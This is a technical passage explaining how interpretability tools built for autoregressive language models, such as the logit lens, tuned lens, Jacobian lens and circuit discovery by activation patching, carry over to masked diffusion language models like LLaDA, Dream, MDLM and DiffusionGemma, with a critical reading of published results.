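# Interpretability tools built for next-token prediction, applied to diffusion language models

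## How diffusion language models write, and what interpretability tools assume

A diffusion language model writes by repeatedly refining a corrupted sequence, predicting many positions at once. Most large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they write left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) per run of the network, with each token depending on the tokens before it. The main commercial argument for diffusion is speed. Mercury 3, a model from Inception, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026). *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's open-weight DiffusionGemma averages around 20 tokens per run of the network.

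Interpretability research tries to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys it at length. Researchers developed most of its tools for language on autoregressive models, and those tools often depend on properties of left-to-right writing, several of which diffusion models lack. Researchers had little reason to spell out these properties because all the models they were studying had them.

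### Writing left to right

Both kinds of model run on the transformer, a network that holds one vector for each position in the text. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at a position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only route by which the content of one position reaches another. Each attention head (a layer has several, running in parallel) computes a weight for every pair of positions, and that weight sets how much the first takes from the second.

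An autoregressive model restricts those weights with a causal mask: a position may attend to itself and to earlier positions, and every weight pointing to the right is zero. The mask fits the way such a model splits up the probability of a text of $L$ tokens,

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Later tokens can't influence earlier positions, so adding a token leaves all earlier states unchanged. The software stores the parts of those states that attention needs (the "KV cache") and reuses them, so each further token takes one forward pass that computes states at only one new position. To trace where the fiftieth token came from, a researcher can examine the vectors at a single position, the forty-ninth, where there is one vector per layer.

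### The masked diffusion objective

The diffusion models that interpretability researchers have studied most are masked diffusion models, whose corruption replaces tokens with a [MASK] symbol. Training takes a clean text $x$, draws a mask rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and masks each token independently with probability $t$. The network receives the damaged text $z$ and predicts the original token at every masked position at once. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

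$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,x,z}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,z_i=\text{MASK}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)\right].$$

The factor $1/t$ compensates for differences in the mask rate $t$. At a rate of 0.1, about a tenth of the tokens contribute to the sum and each counts ten times; at a rate near 1, almost all contribute and each counts about once. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes the network a proper generative model. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same objective as a weighted average of the losses used to train BERT, an older network that fills in blanks. BERT was trained with a fixed share of tokens masked, but a masked diffusion model is trained on every share, from almost none to all, so it can generate text from a fully masked sequence.

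Nie and colleagues also point out that the loss, averaged over training, equals that of a model that predicts tokens one by one in a random order of positions. The network learns to predict a token from whichever other tokens are visible, on either side, so it needs bidirectional attention, which is attention without the causal mask. It does not need $t$ as an input, because the visible tokens already contain everything relevant to the prediction.

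The sum includes only masked positions. As *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out, this means training ignores the network's outputs at visible positions, so those outputs may be anything.

### The decoding loop

To answer a prompt, the model starts with a fully masked answer of a chosen length and runs a fixed number of denoising steps. In each step, the network predicts all masked positions in one forward pass over the whole sequence, then the sampling loop keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. A step from mask rate $t$ to a lower rate $s$ remasks a share $s/t$ of the predictions on average, so a step from 0.5 to 0.25 discards half of them. Tokens that were visible before the step stay as they are. In LLaDA, the model of Nie and colleagues, the next pass receives a plain [MASK] in place of each rejected prediction, with no record of what was predicted.

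The decoding order determines which positions the loop fills at each step. In theory the choice should be random, but in practice Nie and colleagues keep the predictions with the highest probability. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares random order with two more confidence rules. One ranks positions by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and the other ranks them by the entropy of the whole prediction, lowest first. Another option is to split the answer into blocks and fill the blocks from left to right, with the positions inside each block filled in any order.

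This rule lies outside the network's weights, yet it can greatly affect the model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Nie and colleagues' instruction-tuned model scored 72.0% with random order and 12.9% when the loop always kept the most confident predictions. Using confidence-first order within blocks of 32 tokens raised the score to 73.8%. The score fell to 12.9% because the model had been fine-tuned on short answers padded with end-of-text tokens, and confidence-first decoding filled the answer with far too many of them. The base model had not seen this padding, and confidence-first decoding raised its score from 52.3% to 64.7%. Any account of what a diffusion model does on a task therefore applies to the network together with a decoding order.

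When a diffusion language model fills several tokens in the same step, it draws each one independently, given the sequence at the start of the step, as Sahoo and colleagues describe. If two adjacent masks could become "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", the model can therefore produce "San Angeles". More steps mean fewer tokens per step and fewer such mismatches, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises as the number of steps approaches the length of the answer.

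### Four tokens in three steps

Suppose the prompt is "Where is the Louvre?" and the answer has room for four tokens. If the loop takes three evenly spaced steps and rounds down, one token is visible after the first step, two after the second and all four after the third. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Answer as the network receives it | Best guess at each masked position | What the loop keeps |
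|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] | The (0.4), is (0.5), in (0.7), Paris (0.9) | Paris |
| 2 | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] Paris | It (0.6), is (0.6), in (0.9) | in |
| 3 | [MASK] [MASK] in Paris | It (0.8), is (0.9) | It, is |

At the first step, each answer position can attend to the whole question and to the three other answer positions, which are all masked. Each token is guessed without the others, so together the guesses form the ungrammatical "The is in Paris". At the second step, the first three positions can attend to "Paris" on their right, and this later word makes the preposition nearly certain. The network also recomputes the states at the fourth position, although its token is already filled in. At the third step, the first two positions have both "in" and "Paris" to their right. The states above "Paris" change again because that position can now attend to "in", although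 its token stays the same and its output is not used.

An autoregressive model would have needed four passes to write the same answer. The model would have produced the first token, "It", from the question alone, and its hidden states at that position would never have held information from later tokens.

### The models

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides diffusion language models into those trained from scratch and those adapted from autoregressive models. Four models recur in interpretability work, and they include both kinds.

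LLaDA belongs to the first group. Nie and colleagues trained its 8-billion-parameter version from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It has 32 layers, like the autoregressive LLaMA3 8B they compare it with, but no causal mask. Without one, it cannot reuse cached states and must reprocess the full sequence at each denoising step (*Can You Detect the Difference?*, 2025). *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor of the same size, trained on 12 trillion tokens, that keeps the fully bidirectional design. The model in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reaches 100 billion parameters but, unlike LLaDA, starts from an autoregressive model.

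In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and continued training with the masked diffusion loss on 580 billion tokens. They deliberately kept the autoregressive model's shift, in which the vector at position $i$ is used to predict token $i+1$. Dream therefore predicts a masked token from the vector one place to its left, while LLaDA predicts it from the vector at the masked position itself.

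The other two models, MDLM (from Sahoo and colleagues) and SEDD, are small. SEDD, introduced in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023), differs slightly from a model that predicts tokens. For each position and each possible replacement token, it learns how much more or less probable the sequence would become if that token replaced the current one. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studies all four models side by side, using versions of MDLM and SEDD with 124 million parameters each. Experiments that would be slow on LLaDA are practical at that size.

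In all the masked models, a token is final once it is visible. Other diffusion models can revise visible tokens. One version of SEDD corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones, and DiffusionGemma starts from a canvas of random tokens, any of which can change at any step (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). In these models, no symbol marks the unfinished positions, and an ordinary word may be noise.

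### Five assumptions

The tools for autoregressive models take the following for granted, in varying combinations.

1. Each output token has one forward pass that produced it.
2. The state at a position depends only on what lies to its left, and is then fixed.
3. The state at a position is about the next token.
4. The input is complete text, not partly masked text.
5. Whatever passes from one forward pass to the next is readable text, or the model computed it from such text in order.

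Several tools rely on the first assumption to identify which pass to study. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to measure what that state causes. Token attribution scores each input token's influence on an output. Circuit analysis looks for a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that most current circuit methods recover the computation behind one specific token. Steering, which changes activations along a chosen direction while the model generates, is also simple in this setting because it is a single intervention in a left-to-right pass.

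The first assumption fails in the Louvre example. The loop kept the "It" from the third pass, but the second pass had already predicted the same word and the loop had discarded it. Commitment is the point in denoising after which a token, or an attribute of the text such as its topic, no longer changes. A token in a masked model commits at the latest when the loop fills its position, but the network's top prediction may have stopped changing several steps earlier. A researcher who asks which pass produced a word therefore has to specify whether they mean the pass that filled the position or the one where the prediction settled.

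Because a diffusion model recomputes the whole text at every denoising step, it also produces more data to analyze. For a text of 100 positions, an autoregressive model with 32 layers has 32 × 100 = 3,200 layer-position states, and caching lets it compute each one only once. A diffusion model of the same size computes 3,200 states at every step, or 204,800 over 64 steps. The number of attention weights grows by a larger factor, because the diffusion model has no causal mask to remove nearly half of them. One attention head covers 5,050 pairs of positions in the autoregressive model, but 10,000 per step in the diffusion model, or 640,000 over 64 steps. Many of these values may barely change between steps, since the model fills in only one or two tokens at a time. But one new token can alter the states at every position, so a researcher cannot assume that a state measured at step 10 is still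 accurate at step 11.

The second assumption, which follows from the causal mask, is that each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Studies of attention heads rely on this because the known types of head all attend to earlier tokens. Causal tracing relies on it too. This form of activation patching corrupts the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores states one at a time to see which recover it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo and Guo, 2026) explains why the assumption matters here. In a sentence that names a subject and then a relation ("The Louvre is located in"), an autoregressive model must build its states at "Louvre" without access to "is located in", so whatever a patch finds there concerns only the subject and the text before it. With bidirectional attention, those states can also depend on the words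 that follow.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to see which token already scores highest there, and it relies on the third assumption to determine which word to compare that token with. LLaDA and Dream differ on this point, so a reading at the same position can be meaningful in one model and arbitrary in the other. In LLaDA, the final vector at a masked position predicts the token at that position, and the final vector at a visible position has no training target. In Dream, the vector at a visible position predicts the next token if that token is masked, while a masked position followed by a visible token has nothing to predict.

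Tools that learn from a collection of activations depend on the fourth assumption. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. For autoregressive models, researchers collect the training activations from fully visible text, as Wang and colleagues point out. For a diffusion model, they have to choose the mask rates and whether to collect activations at masked positions, visible positions or both. Activations shift with the mask rate, so Zhou and colleagues sample across the whole range. Running LLaDA on clean text does not solve the problem, because the training loss has no terms at a mask rate of zero and the model therefore never had to predict anything on such text.

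The most widely used tool, reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, depends on the fifth assumption. An autoregressive model carries the token it has just written and the cache into its next pass. Nobody can read the cache directly, but the model computed it from the visible text, in order, within a limited number of layers. Engels and colleagues argue that any longer chain of computation has to go through written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) builds on this idea to measure how much sequential computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step. LLaDA meets half of the assumption. Only a partly masked text survives each denoising step, and anyone can read it, but its words arrive out of order, and a conclusion may be in place before the steps that should lead to it. DiffusionGemma also passes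 a vector for each position from one step to the next, which can hold several candidate words at once.

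## The logit lens across layers and denoising steps

The logit lens runs on a diffusion language model with almost no new code, because the model is also a transformer, but interpreting the readout is harder. An autoregressive model makes one prediction per position, and the lens shows how that prediction changes across layers. A diffusion model makes a new prediction at every denoising step, even at positions that are already filled, so a researcher has to choose which predictions to read and what to compare them with.

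### The lens in an autoregressive model

For the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the normalization that the model applies just before it. In a normal run, the later layers would first add their own updates to $h_\ell$, so the lens amounts to setting all those updates to zero. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 and found that GPT-2's readouts converge fairly steadily on its final answer.

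Researchers usually show the result as a grid of layers against positions, with the top token in each cell. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser version for non-experts. In one example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Early layers often give superficial or unrelated tokens, and later layers converge on the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place by the last layer. They stress that the lens is correlational. A token can rank first at some layer without playing any part in the computation, and later layers may overwrite it.

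The lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same format as the last one, and often they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how strongly the readouts favour certain vocabulary items compared with the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For scale, the outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top readout in more than half the layers was often the input token, with no sign of a continuation. The remedy was the tuned lens, which learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

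$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the readout matches the last layer's output as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias.

### Choosing the step, the position and the target

In an autoregressive model that always writes its most probable token, the last layer's top prediction is also the token in the finished text. In a diffusion model, dozens of steps can separate the two, and the prediction can change in between. In the Louvre example, the network first predicted "The" as the opening word, but the finished answer began with "It". If the logit lens decodes "The" from a middle layer at the first step, that layer agrees with the last layer of the same pass but not with the finished text. A middle layer can therefore score low against the finished text either because later layers in the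 same pass changed the prediction or because the network's output changed at a later step. The tuned lens avoids this ambiguity because its target is the last layer of the same pass.

Applying the logit lens at every denoising step may be unnecessary. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.96 to 0.99 between LLaDA's last-layer vectors at consecutive steps, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Neighbouring steps should therefore give similar readings at most positions. However, the average covers all positions, so it could hide a large change at the few that have just been filled.

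LLaDA predicts each masked token at that token's own position, but Dream predicts it one position earlier, so the prediction for the first answer token is at the end of the prompt. Ignoring this shift would match each readout with the wrong token. Comparisons of masked and visible positions in Dream also have to classify each vector by the token it predicts, rather than the token at its own position.

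At a masked position, the logit lens may return the input token, [MASK], if the representation has changed little by the layer being read. Belrose and colleagues saw a different form of this problem in BLOOM. Zhong and colleagues remove [MASK] from the ranking before they take the top prediction.

Some models also have an output head that takes the noise level as an input. MDLM and SEDD use adaptive layer normalization, which rescales and shifts the vector by amounts that depend on the noise level $\sigma$. A typical head of this kind computes

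$$\mathrm{Head}(h,\sigma) = W_U\big[(1+\gamma(\sigma))\odot \mathrm{Norm}(h) + \beta(\sigma)\big],$$

where $\gamma(\sigma)$ and $\beta(\sigma)$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The unembedding alone is only part of this head. LLaDA and Dream have no such input.

### Agreement as a surface over layers and steps

Zhou and colleagues built their diffusion logit lens mainly to choose layers for their sparse autoencoders. They generated texts with all four models and, at each step $t$ and layer $\ell$, took the top token

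$$\hat{y}_t^{\ell} = \arg\max\; W_U h_t^{\ell}$$

at every position. They then computed agreement, the share of positions where this token matches the finished text. Plotted against layer and step, agreement forms a surface. For MDLM and SEDD they ran the lens twice, once with the unembedding alone (the "raw" lens) and once with the full output head at the correct noise level (the "conditioned" lens).

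| Model | Texts | Steps | Highest agreement, raw | Highest agreement, conditioned | How agreement rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124M parameters | 200 | 128 | 8% | 87% | Gradually, over layers and steps |
| SEDD, 124M | 200 | 256 | 72% | 86% | Gradually, over layers and steps |
| Dream, 7B | 100 | 64 | 93% | does not apply | Sharply, near layer 22 of 28 |
| LLaDA, 8B | 64 | 64 | 100% | does not apply | Sharply, near layer 26 of 32 |

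The gradual pattern is clearest in MDLM's conditioned readouts, which improve along both axes. MDLM has twelve layers, numbered here from 0 to 11.

| Layer | Step 0 | Step 64 | Step 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 11 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

At step 0, the whole sequence is masked, and agreement is just under 4% at each of layers 5 to 11. A readout that predicted the same very common token at every position, such as a comma or "the", would score about as well. Agreement increases with depth once some text is unmasked, and at step 64 it rises from 11.3% at the first layer to 60.1% at the last.

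### How much of the agreement is trivial

These scores pool masked and visible positions. In a masked diffusion model, a visible token does not change, so a readout that repeats it counts as correct even though it predicts nothing. Belrose and colleagues treated repeating input tokens in BLOOM as a failure of the logit lens.

Zhou and colleagues also report masked positions separately for MDLM, which makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. If a share $v$ of positions is visible, pooled agreement is

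$$a = v\,a_{\text{visible}} + (1-v)\,a_{\text{masked}}.$$

At the last layer and step, $a$ is 86.9% and $a_{\text{masked}}$ is 53.1%. These figures require $v$ to be at least 72%, even if the readout is right at every visible position. Masked positions can therefore account for at most 15 of the 86.9 percentage points, so more than four-fifths of the matches are at tokens already in place. The true proportion is probably higher. If the loop fills positions at an even rate, about 99% of them are visible by the last of 128 steps, and the overall figure of 87% is almost no evidence about prediction.

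Zhou and colleagues also report agreement above 80% at visible positions from layer 5 onward. By the same arithmetic, this can't be true at the last step. At least 72% of positions are visible then, so pooled agreement at layer 5 would have to exceed 57%, but it is 54.9%.

LLaDA's 100% at the last layer and last step is what a correctly implemented lens should give if the sampler always takes the top prediction. The sampler fills the remaining masks from the last layer's predictions, so the readout at those positions matches the finished text. At visible positions, the readout only has to repeat the input. MDLM scores 53.1% at masked positions, probably because its standard sampler draws tokens at random from the predicted distribution and so often writes a token other than the top one.

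The more important evidence comes from the masked positions, where agreement at MDLM's last layer rises from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model planning tokens it has yet to write. The rise shows that the network often favours the eventual token while the position is still masked. But a word is easier to guess when most of its neighbours are visible, so agreement would rise even if the model made each prediction afresh. Planning is a stronger claim, and supporting it would require showing that the early prediction affects what the model goes on to write.

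Zhong and colleagues also separate masked from visible positions. They ran LLaDA on ten GSM8K problems and scored each layer's predictions against the finished text. Accuracy improves with depth in both groups and is higher at visible positions at every layer. The gain at masked positions confirms that late layers do more than preserve the tokens they receive. But some masked positions are much closer to being filled than others. The answers had 128 positions in blocks of 32, and denoising took 64 steps, or about 16 per block. While the first block is being filled, the masks in the last block are at least 32 steps from being filled. A curve that averages over both blocks mixes predictions that are about to be written with very early guesses. Grouping masked positions by the number of steps left before they are filled would separate these cases.

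### Dream's late decline

In Dream, agreement at visible positions peaks at 97.6% at step 32 and then falls to 66.4% at step 63, the last of the 64. The drop doesn't affect the text, because the generation loop doesn't change visible tokens. Zhou and colleagues point out that the entropy of Dream's predictions falls and then rises again. They conclude that nearly complete text is outside what the model saw in training.

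This explanation is hard to reconcile with training that covers every mask rate, including very low ones. But the loss ignores visible tokens, so training doesn't keep the outputs at those positions from drifting. That would allow a decline, but it doesn't explain why agreement is so high halfway through, when the outputs at visible positions are equally untrained. Comparing masked and visible targets at matched mask rates would help identify the cause. If agreement at the remaining masked tokens also fell late in generation, the problem would be with the network's predictions in general. A decline only at visible tokens would matter much less, since the sampling loop never uses those outputs.

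### What the noise level adds

Zhou and colleagues take the gap between 8% and 87% on MDLM, the study's most striking result, as proof that noise conditioning transforms the representation. They describe intermediate states as essentially unreadable without the noise level. In practice, a researcher who applied the bare unembedding to MDLM would wrongly conclude that its layers contain almost no information about the text.

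The explanation is less certain, because the conditioned lens adds normalization and a learned scale and shift as well as the noise level. Dividing a vector by its length does not change which token ranks first. The scale $\gamma$ can, by giving some coordinates more weight, and so can the shift $\beta$, by adding a different fixed amount to each token's score. Both could matter even if they were the same at every noise level. Running the full head with the wrong value of $\sigma$ would test this. If agreement stayed near 87%, the missing scale and shift would account for the gap, and the noise level would be almost irrelevant. That outcome is plausible, since the visible tokens already contain everything a masked model needs for its prediction.

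SEDD shares MDLM's architecture and training data, yet its raw lens reaches 72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that SEDD's training objective makes its states nine times as readable without conditioning. But the 72% also pools masked and visible positions, and they give no separate figure for the masked ones, so it could largely reflect visible tokens that are easy to recognise in SEDD's residual stream. The difference between the two models may therefore reflect how they store visible tokens more than how they predict masked ones.

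### Late readouts and early computation

Zhou and colleagues report that agreement appears abruptly in the larger models. Their summary lists only the layers from 22 onward in Dream and from 26 onward in LLaDA as contributing to it, which puts the onset about four-fifths of the way through each network. The exact onset is uncertain by a layer or two because they read only about half of the layers, 15 in Dream and 17 in LLaDA.

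Zhong and colleagues describe LLaDA differently. The vectors at adjacent layers have an average cosine similarity of 0.930, which suggests many small corrections and no sudden change. They also tested the model on ten problems with layers removed during generation. The intact model solved 70%. Removing a single layer lowered this to 60.9% on average, while removing layers 1 to 4 lowered it to 0%, layers 15 to 18 to 30%, and layers 29 to 32 to 10%. Ten problems is a tiny sample, but a fall from 70% to zero is hard to attribute to chance, so the early layers are clearly necessary.

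The two sets of results are compatible if the lens measures when a prediction becomes readable in the output format, which can be long after the network has computed most of it. The sharpness of the onset may also depend on how the lens is defined. Zhou and colleagues' formula multiplies the residual stream directly by the unembedding, while Zhong and colleagues first apply the final normalization, whose learned weights can change the ranking of tokens.

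A late onset also appears in autoregressive models. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) compares three readouts of the same states in OLMo3-7B, which has 32 layers. At one position, the logit lens gives the model's eventual token from layer 24 onward, and the Jacobian lens, described below, gives it from layer 20. A third method, which runs the state through the model's own later layers, gives it from layer 16. The layer at which the eventual token first appears therefore depends heavily on the readout.

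The contrast between gradual change in small models and abrupt change in large ones rests on only four models, which also differ in architecture, training data and type of lens. Protein models allow a cleaner comparison because one family comes in many sizes. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) applied the tuned lens to models that predict the amino acids in a protein, including some trained by diffusion. In the ESM2 family, which learns by filling in masked amino acids, the lens's agreement with the full model's top prediction rises with depth, and in the larger versions the biggest gains come in the last layers. This supports a link between size and late readouts in networks with bidirectional attention. It also suggests that the raw lens does not fully explain the late readouts, since the tuned lens learns to correct for changes in format between layers.

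### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the logit lens's assumption of a shared format with a measurement. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it for autoregressive models. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of an output changes when each coordinate of an input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these matrices over many texts and positions:

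$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the state and $t'$ is a position whose final vector it might affect. The matrix $J_\ell$ translates a vector at layer $\ell$ into its average effect on the final layer, and the unembedding turns that effect into words. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, although it beat the other two lenses when fitted on as few as ten.

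Because the average includes later positions, the readout lists words that the state makes the model more likely to produce now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" over a range of layers, then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers. On a multi-step question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. It is trained to match the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

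The J-lens is also limited, because a single average matrix cannot capture what the later layers do with a state in one particular text. *Lexical Reference Frames* gives this as the reason the J-lens returned unrelated tokens before layer 20 in the OLMo example.

### Targets on both sides

In an autoregressive model, the condition $t' \ge t$ changes nothing, because a state cannot affect earlier positions and so every Jacobian that points to the left is zero. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) makes the same point about Mamba, a type of network that reads text from left to right without attention. Gurnee and colleagues' pseudocode omits the condition. It adds up the final vectors at all positions and differentiates the sum, and the causal mask removes the leftward terms.

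That code would run without errors on a model with bidirectional attention, but it would compute something different. The sum would include every pair of state and target, and in almost half of them the target comes before the state. In an autoregressive model reading 100 tokens, the first position can affect 100 targets and the last can affect only one, so early positions tend to dominate the average. With bidirectional attention, every position can affect 100 targets. A high-ranking word would then be one that the state promotes anywhere in the text, including at earlier positions.

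Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the targets to the state's own position or to strictly later ones, and the results changed little. Neither variant includes earlier targets, so this is only limited evidence that the choice of targets matters little in diffusion models. In a masked model, including visible positions as targets would also add untrained outputs to the average. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and its method is a possible template. It counts only text positions as targets, and it averages over image, text and formatting tokens separately so that each group has equal weight. It also drops the condition $t' \ge t$ for the image encoder, because image patches have no place in the order of the text. A version for masked diffusion models would count only masked positions as targets and give each range of mask rates equal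 weight.

The Jacobian also covers only one forward pass. In LLaDA, a state can influence later steps by changing which token the denoising loop writes, but that choice is discrete and has no useful derivative. The J-lens therefore measures a state's effect within one denoising step and misses any effect that passes through the tokens written in that step.

### From Gemma to DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is a convenient test case because it was further trained from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and can run with either causal or bidirectional attention. The test used three J-lenses fitted on Wikipedia text, one for Gemma 4 and one for each of DiffusionGemma's attention modes. The two causal lenses averaged over current and later target positions, and the bidirectional lens averaged over every position on the canvas, the stretch of text being refined. Each lens was applied to both models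 on tasks from Gurnee and colleagues' study in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word. The score was the share of all combinations of layer and position where that word was among the lens's top twenty tokens.

Gemma's lens largely keeps working on DiffusionGemma, even though the two models' vectors for the same input grow less alike in deeper layers, partly because of the extra training and partly because of the change in attention. The directions associated with particular words seem to be preserved better than the overall geometry. However, the score is lenient, since a word ranked twentieth counts as much as a word ranked first. The result is also weak evidence about LLaDA, which was not adapted from an autoregressive model whose directions it could retain. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* reports that the simpler logit lens is useful on DiffusionGemma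 as well, including on the vectors that the model passes between denoising steps.

On some problems, the J-lens shows a word at a position before the one where it appears. In one calculation, a number was among the top five tokens at a position to its left. Bidirectional attention may have carried the number back to that position, but an autoregressive model can produce a similar pattern by computing later words in advance. On a poetry task, the lens showed the rhyme word a line early in Gemma as well, where the causal mask blocks access to later text. DiffusionGemma can also spread a token over neighbouring positions while its exact place is undecided.

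If the earlier position copied the number, the readout should appear only after the number is on the canvas, and it should disappear under causal attention, which prevents that position from attending to later ones. If the model anticipated the number, the readout could appear while the later position still held noise, and it could remain under causal attention.

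## Attention heads and circuits without a causal mask

The logit lens can reveal a number at a position to the left of where the model writes it, but it cannot show whether attention moved the number there. To test that, researchers change one part of the computation and measure the effect on the output. A series of such tests can isolate a circuit. The method needs few changes to work on a single denoising step. A whole generation is much harder to analyse because, in a masked diffusion model, only discrete tokens pass from one step to the next.

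### Finding a circuit in an autoregressive model

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual procedure, which starts from a behaviour that researchers can measure. For example, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the autoregressive model GPT-2 Small completes the year with 18 or a higher number. Researchers measure this behaviour by subtracting the total probability of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones.

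Researchers then draw the network as a graph, usually with attention heads and MLPs as its nodes. Each node adds its output to the residual stream and every later node reads the sum, so each node has an edge to every later node. No edge runs backwards, so the graph has no cycles. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small.

Activation patching tests these edges. For each prompt, researchers write a corrupted version, here with a start year ending in 01, so that it no longer rules out low endings. They run the model on the original prompt but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt. If the measure barely changes, they discard the edge. Conmy and colleagues automated this search, working from the output back to the input. On the year task, their algorithm kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.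 The outcome depends on the prompts and measure chosen. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore cautions that a patch is evidence of a causal contribution under one set-up, not a complete explanation.

Testing every edge this way takes a forward pass per edge. Edge attribution patching, introduced by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

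$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The first factor measures how much the signal on the edge would change, and the second how sensitive the loss is to that change. This is a straight-line approximation, and it can be poor. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs.

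The last stage is to test whether the selected edges are enough. Researchers give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value and run the model again. If $m$ is the measure in this run, and $b$ and $b'$ are its values for the whole model on original and corrupted prompts, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that score at least 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the edges. The test is necessary because two circuits can overlap heavily and still differ in how well they reproduce the behaviour. They found that edge attribution patching and EAP-IG both recovered most of the components in known circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

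### One step and many steps

Removing the causal mask doesn't create cycles within a forward pass. Positions 3 and 8 can attend to each other, but each uses the other's output from the layer below. All the tests above therefore work on a single denoising step.

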